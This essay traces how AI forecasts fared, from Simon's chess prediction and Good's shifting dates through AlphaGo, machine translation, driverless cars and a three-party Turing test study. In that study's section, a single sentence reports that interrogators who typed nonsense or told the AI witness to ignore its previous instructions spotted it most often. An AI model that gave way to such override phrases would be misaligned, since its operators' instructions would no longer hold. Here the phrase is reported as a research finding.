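When William Rapaport, a computer scientist, asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared in print, Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He added, "(Some people never seem to learn.)" He must have been judging the predictions by what he foresaw and not by when he expected it. Simon has a case by that standard, which was also Clarke's, but he had said ten years, and the chess prediction came true thirty years late.

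### Good's moving dates

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published forecasts in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970, which show how his view changed. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central guess. The estimate assumed that someone would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that once such a machine existed, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

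In his 1962 forecast, Good suggested that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one to match a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate the baby Newton and ask it to design its successor. Good put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

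| Year of statement | Goal | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989, centred on 1979 | 13–30 |
| 1962 | A machine as clever as a baby, then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004, centred on 1994 | 14–34 |

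Good was more careful than most, since he gave ranges and conditions. Even so, his central date moved fifteen years later in the eleven years between 1959 and 1970. (Part of this may be due to the goal, which had become more demanding.)

Minsky was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he meant by 1992 to 1997, though people could disagree about what counts as "substantially solved".

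### Two quotations that mislead

In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", a statement often quoted in accounts of early AI. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon discusses which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon expected people and machines to divide the work according to comparative advantage, each doing what it was relatively best at. People would keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

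Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI. It certainly shows that Simon didn't expect everyone to be out of work by 1980. But his technical claim can still be read as nearly as bold as it sounds, because he contrasted what machines would be capable of "technologically" with what people would go on doing "economically". A person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could also do, if the machine is more useful elsewhere.

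In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky had told him that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly said they needed fifteen years.

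Minsky denied saying it. According to two histories of the field, he wrote a rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that nobody had ever demonstrated the robot to Darrach. The article claimed that Shakey could roam the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

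Minsky may still have said something of the kind. Muehlhauser did not have the text of the rebuttal, and Minsky's account in the 1990s of what he had believed in 1970 is weak evidence. But a denial at the time is some evidence that he didn't say it, as is the rest of the article. The safest source for Minsky's view is what he published under his own name in 1967, which gave a timescale of one generation.

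### The cautious

In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published a widely read paper on "man-computer symbiosis", in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

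McCarthy's version of the joke is better known. He told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this is from 1977, after the first wave of optimism had collapsed, so it is weak evidence for what admirers quote it to prove, that the founders were never as rash as people think. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that when McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, the goal was a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and McCarthy may have become more cautious because that goal wasn't met.

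Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people, if they ever came, were "a long way in the future". He thought good machine translation would require some primitive notion of meaning and might take some time. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they project exponential growth as if it were linear and imagine faster trains instead of aeroplanes.

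At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, one in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has an easily described job. This is a good description of a modern neural network. The simulated nerve nets he knew of then had a few thousand cells at most, and he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two.

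Some listeners at the same panel were little swayed by the optimists' authority. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, had given a talk on what computers could not do. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce answered that he was not at all converted. Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.) Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

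A sceptical view was available at the time, at least to people who looked for it. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than fifteen hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared the excitement. With more than forty hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published his attack on the field in 1965. He admits that he cannot read these texts without hindsight.

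After about 1973, researchers mostly stopped naming dates for human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mainly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task, such as configuring a customer's computer order. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers, who remembered the 1960s, warned their colleagues about a coming "AI winter". Researchers who had learned to distrust early dates had no similar reason to watch for an early arrival, which may partly explain why capable language programs surprised so many of them.

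### Counting the forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of predictions, since famous quotations cannot show how researchers in general have forecast. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI comparable to a person.

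Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, so a forecast like Good's "1994 ± 10" would become 1994. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, Armstrong used that year. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of partial or superhuman AI. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could mean a range or an end date. The method makes the forecasts comparable, but it discards what the more careful forecasters said about their own uncertainty.

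The forecast dates varied widely, often by fifty years, but about a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Fifteen forecasts had already failed by 2012, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those of the other forecasts. According to a popular explanation, twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala call the evidence for this weak. Forecasters may also choose twenty because it is a round number. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years will eventually be right, so the pattern cannot show that the latest such forecast is wrong.

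They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", Kevin Kelly's name for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. This counts against the law as Kelly stated it, but people may still like to predict AI within their lifetimes, whatever their age, as Minsky did in 1961.

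### An error in a spreadsheet

In their most quoted result, Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert and non-expert forecasts looked almost identical. They counted 21 of the 62 expert forecasts and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts in the 16-to-25-year window. They concluded that expertise added nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim two years later.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert forecasts rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published data did not divide people into these two groups. One set of columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, such as by a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts. It was applied to 62 forecasts, and Sotala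 agreed that the pair had probably misread it as a list of experts.

The supposed non-experts therefore included Marcus Hutter, a well-known AI theorist, while the journalist Darrach was among the experts, presumably because of his article in *Life*. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others were in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others. These double entries make up just over a tenth of the data. The larger problem is that both groups mixed experts with non-experts, so comparing them cannot support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike. The overall spread of dates and the test of lifetimes do not depend on that column, so they are unaffected.

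Armstrong then counted the forecasts again by the forecaster's actual occupation, using a slightly wider window. AGI researchers are those who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine as versatile as a person.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
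| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect such a machine soon are the most likely to work on one. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to choose a date more than 75 years away as one in the supposedly favourite window. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except these other AI researchers, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". Grace did not have time to redo the full analysis.

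### Whose forecasts these are

Even with a correct column, the collection would not have been a fair sample. Muehlhauser grouped the 65 forecasts in an edited version by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen were by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for about 70 per cent of the forecasts.

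The futurists read and answered one another, so their eighteen forecasts provide much less evidence than eighteen independent opinions would. The people who assembled the collection also belonged to the same social circles. The Singularity Institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the institute's founders was among the futurists. Searchers who knew other people, such as ordinary machine-learning researchers, might have compiled a quite different list.

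A literature search cannot find the views of people who never published a date. Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most early AI scientists were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Journalists and historians have repeated "within ten years" because it is more quotable than "I do not know". The collection is good evidence that confident people disagreed widely and were often wrong, but it cannot show what a typical researcher privately expected in 1965, and nobody surveyed the field until 1972.

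## How six long-named goals were reached or not

Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of human-level AI, and people will probably disagree about whether they came true. Narrower goals, such as winning a chess match, are easier to judge because the result is usually clear. Machines have now reached four goals that people named by the 1960s: chess, Go, translation and conversation. This section also covers driverless cars, which are only partly here, and household robots, which are hardly here at all, because the four successes alone would suggest that every named goal is eventually reached.

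### Chess

Claude Shannon set the goal in 1950 in "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess". He explained that a machine could list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It would score the resulting positions, mostly by counting pieces, and choose the move that left it best off against the opponent's best replies.

Shannon doubted that this would work well. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions, and even at a million positions a second the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move. He preferred a program that examined only the promising lines, as strong players do, but he gave no date for reaching the goal.

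Others saw chess as far more significant than Shannon did. According to a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess contained "the core of human intellectual behavior". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess.

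IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would do this within ten years. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have searched Shannon's billion positions in about five seconds. It used some expert knowledge, which grandmasters had helped to tune, and it searched some lines more deeply than others. But The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) fairly described the balance as a moderate amount of chess knowledge and "a huge amount of blind, high-speed searching power".

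Researchers had known the basic chess-playing procedure for 47 years. They still needed speed, which IBM got from hundreds of chips built only for chess. The machine could not play draughts or hold a conversation. People who had expected a champion chess computer to be a thinking machine were right that one would be built, but wrong about almost everything else they expected it to do.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player has around 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting stones is a poor way to tell who is winning. I. J. Good discussed a Go-playing computer in *The Mystery of Go*, a 1965 New Scientist article excerpted on the blog Isegoria. He expected Go to be harder for a computer than chess because its principles were more a matter of judgement. He thought programmers would have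 to spell out those principles or write a program that learned.

Smithsonian recounts that after Deep Blue's victory, critics said chess had been easy and Go was the true test. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, told the New York Times in July 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at the game, "maybe even longer". He based this on the existing programs, which a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of Go programs in 1997, but it gave him no way to tell how fast a different kind of program might improve.

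People also disagreed about the method. David Fotland, who wrote one of the few commercial Go programs, thought a strong one would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than chess had. ChessBase's *Forget chess* replied that a "number-crunching brute force solution" was far more likely to come first, as it had in chess. One of Deep Blue's designers predicted in 2007 that brute force would produce a champion within ten years. A champion program did arrive close to that date, but not through brute force.

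Go programs improved from 2006, when programmers began having them finish the game thousands of times with largely random moves and favour the moves that led to the most wins. This method avoided the need for a good way to score positions. Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers* that one such program, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013. But Crazy Stone had a head start of four stones, and in 2014 it lost an even match to a strong German amateur.

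Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014), a repost of a Wired article, called expert-level Go "one of AI's greatest unsolved riddles". Rémi Coulom, a leading expert on computer Go who wrote the program Crazy Stone, told Wired that winning without a handicap might take ten years, though he did not like to make predictions.

It took 17 months. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Lee had expected to win by about that margin. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in all three of their games.

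AlphaGo kept the search and the simulated games but added two neural networks. One suggested moves worth considering, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained them on millions of positions from games between strong human players, and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The last thing needed was therefore a learned substitute for the judgement that Good had found mysterious in 1965. He had named learning as one of two ways to get it.

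The Times had written in 1997 that a computer Go champion would be a sign of artificial intelligence becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo was not such a sign, but its method applied more widely than Deep Blue's. A version DeepMind announced in October 2017 learned only by playing itself, and a close successor also learned chess this way. Fotland was therefore partly right about what researchers would learn from Go, although nobody has shown that AlphaGo thought much like a person.

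### Translation

Warren Weaver, an American mathematician and research administrator, proposed translation by computer in a 1949 memorandum. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University held a public demonstration in New York of a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 words and six rules of grammar, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The New York Times and other major papers reported the demonstration's success on their front pages the next day.

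Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the experiment, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages (Hutchins, 2004). He thought 100 rules would be enough to handle 20,000 words. That is 80 times the experiment's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules, so he assumed that the number of rules would grow much more slowly than the vocabulary.

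A press report from 1954, reprinted in Hutchins (1994), shows another reason for his confidence. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had chosen Russian because it was difficult, and they reasoned that a system able to translate Russian could handle anything. They had also chosen the sentences. Success on a few dozen prepared sentences could not tell them how many new rules the next thousand would need. (The same report says that when an operator typed in something incoherent, the machine stopped and rang a bell. Modern language models would often be better for having the bell.)

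In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good automatic translation of ordinary text was out of reach. In his example, a child finds his toy box, and the text says "the box was in the pen". To translate "pen" correctly, one has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing instrument. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that programmers could write down all the other facts like it.

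Six years later ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. According to a leading textbook cited by Muehlhauser, the government then cancelled all its funding for the work. The committee was right that no such translation was imminent, and the latest date Dostert had given had passed seven years earlier.

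Progress in machine translation resumed when researchers stopped writing the translation rules themselves. Around 1990 a group at IBM used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how often each word or phrase in one language corresponded to one in the other. Google began offering free translation by a similar method in 2006. The translations were rough but often good enough to show what a page was about.

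In late 2016 Google began to replace this system with a neural network. Earlier programs translated a sentence in short pieces and put them together. The network converted the whole sentence into sets of numbers, then produced the translation one piece at a time, so each choice could depend on the whole original and on the words already chosen. Translations became noticeably more fluent within weeks. The following year, researchers working on this goal designed the transformer, which today's chatbots use, and tested it mainly on translation.

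In 2026 anyone with a phone can read a foreign newspaper or get through a conversation in a foreign pharmacy. Language models usually choose the right meaning of "pen" without being specially trained for translation. The results are worse in languages with little written text, and a fluent sentence can still be wrong, so courts and hospitals have reason to keep human translators. Literary translators also disagree about what a good translation is. The date when this goal was reached is therefore less definite than the date for chess. For general text that a reader can mostly trust, 2016 is a reasonable choice, but someone who only wanted the gist could choose 2006.

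Translation is also the goal whose achievement is hardest to dismiss, because Bar-Hillel had said in advance that it required knowledge of the world, and programs now translate his example sentence. Either they have something that serves the same function as such knowledge, or translation needed less of it than he believed.

### Conversation

Alan Turing named this goal in 1950 and expected a machine to play his imitation game well in about fifty years. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and turned the user's own sentence into a question, so if someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask why they were unhappy. The program contained no information about what unhappiness is. Some users confided in it anyway, and this disturbed Weizenbaum so much that he became a prominent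 critic of AI.

From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize held nearly annual contests in which judges chatted with people and programs. Each contest gave an award to the most human-like program, but no program won the larger prize for passing as a person. Entrants learned to steer the conversation and dodge questions. The best-known success of this approach came at a separate contest in London in 2014, where a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) lists the program's tricks, which included changing the subject, answering with questions, making jokes and inserting typing errors. The boy's age and foreign birth made the program's other mistakes seem excusable.

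### A low-key release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a "research release" and warning that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. According to Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, company leaders had presented it to staff as a "low-key research preview".

OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison (2025), its leaders had shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on more specialised products, then changed course in November when those failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," co-founder Greg Brockman told Forbes. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* adds that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Two similar systems from Meta had recently gone badly, and Meta had withdrawn one, Galactica,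 after three days.

By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). OpenAI's staff had used such models every day but didn't foresee how much everyone else would want one. Language researchers who tried GPT-3 in 2020 had already been surprised that a program could do these things at all. The public was surprised by the program's abilities and its popularity at the same time.

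The last step towards AI's surprising ability was training a very large network on a very large amount of text. It became surprisingly popular only after further training on people's judgements of its answers and the release of a free web page with a text box.

### Two changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks when he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about their dangers. He had previously thought that machines cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Smithsonian's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new, tentative estimate as 5 to 20 years.

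Hinton had not doubted that neural networks would work, but for years he had considered them inferior to the brain. Now he suspected that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better". DW reported that he told the New York Times the difference between five years earlier and the present was scary if projected forward.

In Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter said he had expected anything even remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and had thought of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He was shaken as AI reached one goal after another: chess, then Go, then translation, then answering difficult questions in ordinary language. The mechanism also surprised him. A language model passes signals through its network in one direction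 for each piece of text it produces, and he would never have thought that anything deep could come out of that.

Hofstadter's published doubts support his account. Besides the speculation about chess, he wrote an essay in The Atlantic in 2018 about the shallowness of Google Translate. But he was alarmed well before ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his who studies intelligence in people and machines, opens a 2019 book with a meeting at Google in May 2014 at which he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He was still critical of the technology in July 2023, when The Decoder (2023) reported his warning that people who took GPT-4 for a reliable authority could undermine "the very nature of truth".

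Two famous people don't represent a whole field, but their cases are still useful. Both had every reason to pay attention, since Hinton had built much of the technology himself, and neither complained that he had lacked information.

### Jones and Bergen's imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego began with a simpler version of Turing's game, in which an interrogator talks to one partner for five minutes and then says whether that partner is human. Their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA 22 per cent.

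Turing's own version is harder, because the interrogator compares a person and a machine directly and knows that one of each is present. Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They released the results in 2025 and published the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026.

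Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen, then had to choose the human. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Some models received only the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators took the machine for the human at these rates:

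| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona identified the human significantly less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they were noticing real differences between the two partners but drawing the wrong conclusion about which was human. Without the persona, the same model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

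Most interrogators made small talk, and they based their choices on style and the flow of the conversation far more often than on knowledge or reasoning. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this. Ignorance helped a witness seem human, and one interrogator chose correctly because the human "didn't know something that any AI should know".

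The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the bar was artificially low, and that fooling many people for a few minutes is different from fooling "a trained judge for hours". Jones and Bergen then gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes per game. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that GPT-5 passed for the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, both with personas, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. The longer games answer part of Marcus's objection, but they still lasted minutes rather than hours, and none of the participants were trained judges.

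Turing, though, wanted an interrogator who was not an expert on machines, as *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out. His forecast also required the machine to fool interrogators in only 30 per cent of games. Averaged over both groups, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa managed that even without a persona. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of that threshold among the Prolific participants, so reaching it is little evidence of thinking.

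Another problem is that the experimenters wrote the persona after trying several prompts on seven models, so some of the insight into how to seem human was theirs. Bergen accepts this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

The goal was reached about 25 years after Turing's date, but it did not settle what he had hoped it would. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people think language models passed and are therefore intelligent, some think they passed but are not intelligent, and others think they never passed. Turing may not have minded, since his student Robin Gandy recalled, as repeated in Communications of the ACM, that Turing wrote the 1950 paper quickly, read the best parts aloud with relish, and regarded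 it as propaganda for computing.

### Driverless cars and household robots

At the New York World's Fair of 1939, General Motors showed visitors a huge model of America in 1960, with cars that kept their distance automatically on special highways. In 1960, drivers still steered for themselves. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98 per cent of the steering while they worked the pedals. Someone watching the trip could easily have overestimated how close cars were to driving themselves.

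In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 150 miles. The best entry covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and companies soon began working on self-driving cars too. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

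In October 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. As of 2026, it operates in several American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu runs similar services. The cars combine cameras, radar and lasers with detailed maps, and neural networks identify what the sensors detect. Staff can advise a car remotely when its software cannot resolve a situation.

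The last requirement was years of driving to find and fix rare failures, more than any single invention. That work can go wrong, as it did in 2023 when a car belonging to Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi project. No one can yet buy the car people had imagined, which would drive anywhere, in any weather, while its owner slept.

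Household robots are further behind. People imagined them before computers existed, and Isaac Asimov's 1940 story "Robbie" featured one in a family home. In a 1978 article that Muehlhauser found, John McCarthy predicted that domestic robots would take "five to 500 years," the same range he had given for AI a year earlier, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2478.

As of 2026, nobody sells a general household robot. Such a robot would need hands that can handle eggs, zips and wet dishes in an untidy home, and it would have to be safe around children every day. The robot vacuum cleaner, on sale since 2002, has sold in large numbers, but it does only one job on a flat floor. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a human-shaped home robot at $20,000. It said that for chores the robot had not learned, an employee could guide it remotely through the owner's house. The employee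 would see inside the home through the robot's cameras, so this is not yet the independent household robot of fiction.

These failures show that success at chess, Go, translation and conversation was a poor guide to what would come next, not that the unmet goals are impossible. Someone in 1960 would probably have expected a machine that could clear a table to come before one that could discuss Shakespeare.

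### The AI effect

Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop counting it as intelligence. This habit is called the AI effect. Shannon saw it coming in 1950, when he wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to restrict their idea of thinking. After 1997 most people chose the second option. "We change our definition," Mitchell says in Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*. She recalls that in the early 1990s many experts still thought grandmaster chess required human-like intelligence. (They were a little late, since a forerunner of Deep Blue had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.)

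AI researchers are understandably annoyed when they reach a target that critics set and the critics set another. Go replaced chess as the target within two months of Deep Blue's victory.

But it is sometimes right to change one's mind about a test after seeing how a machine passed it. People who play chess well use abilities that also help them elsewhere, so chess looked like a sign of those abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play without them. The 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes says that somebody might have noticed earlier how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Chess was a poor test, and people discovered this by building Deep Blue, so they were not belittling the machine when they said so.

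One way to tell a fair objection from a moved goalpost is to check whether anyone made it before the machine succeeded. People had already questioned whether conversation was a good test of intelligence. ELIZA showed in the 1960s that a program could seem to understand without understanding anything, and philosophers have argued since at least 1980 about whether correct answers are enough. Jones himself tells Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* that a major criticism of the test has been its "super behaviorist perspective", which treats intelligent behaviour as the whole of intelligence. By contrast, critics said before programs could translate well that translation would require knowledge of the world, so it is harder to claim now that it never required such knowledge.

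Some researchers would rather stop using human imitation as a yardstick. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in Science that criticises the test's continuing influence on how people think about AI. Dropping the yardstick may be sensible for measuring machines, but it does not excuse old forecasts. Simon's chess forecast was off by thirty years whether or not chess needs intelligence. The AI effect can also make the next success more surprising, because someone who dismisses each one as a trick has no reason to expect the tricks to add up to intelligence.

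### The gaps in years

The years below are counted from an early, clear statement of each goal. Choosing a different statement would change some of them by a decade or more. Each forecast is one that people at the time took seriously, not an average of expert opinion. A plus sign means the gap is still growing in 2026.

| Goal | Named | Forecast date | Reached | Years from naming | Forecast error |
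|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1950 | 1967 | 1997 | 47 | 30 years too early |
| Go champion | 1965 | 2097 or later | 2016 | 51 | At least 81 years too late |
| Useful translation of general text | 1949 | 1957–1959 | 2016 | 67 | 57–59 years too early |
| Five minutes of conversation that passes as human | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 | 75 | About 25 years too early |
| Driverless taxis in limited areas | 1939 | 1960 | 2020 | 81 | 60 years too early |
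| A car that drives itself anywhere | 1939 | 1960 | Not yet | 87+ | 66+ years too early |
| A general household robot | 1940 | 1983–2478 | Not yet | 86+ | None yet |

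## What was missing: computing power, data or ideas

Each goal in AI lacked something different. Chess programs needed speed, Go programs needed a learned way to judge who was winning, and translation programs improved once they could learn from existing translations. People who study AI as a whole disagree about whether slow computers, a lack of training data or a lack of good ideas held it back most. The answer matters for forecasting, because anyone who had known which of the three would arrive last could have tracked its progress to estimate when AI would arrive.

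### From the artificial neuron to GPT-3

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron, a unit that switches on when enough of its inputs are on. They showed that a network of such units could carry out logical operations. Their network had no way to learn, and nobody yet had a general-purpose electronic computer to run it on.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958. His perceptron adjusted its connection strengths whenever it gave a wrong answer, and it could learn to tell simple shapes apart. Because it had only one layer of adjustable connections, it could not learn even a rule like "one or the other, but not both". More layers would have solved this, but nobody had a practical way to work out which connection in an early layer had caused a mistake.

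Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and lists two later reinventions. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues combined it with a convolutional network, a design from the early 1980s that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Researchers now had most of the ideas behind the breakthrough of 2012, but no machines that could train networks with many layers on a large scale, and few big collections of labelled examples.

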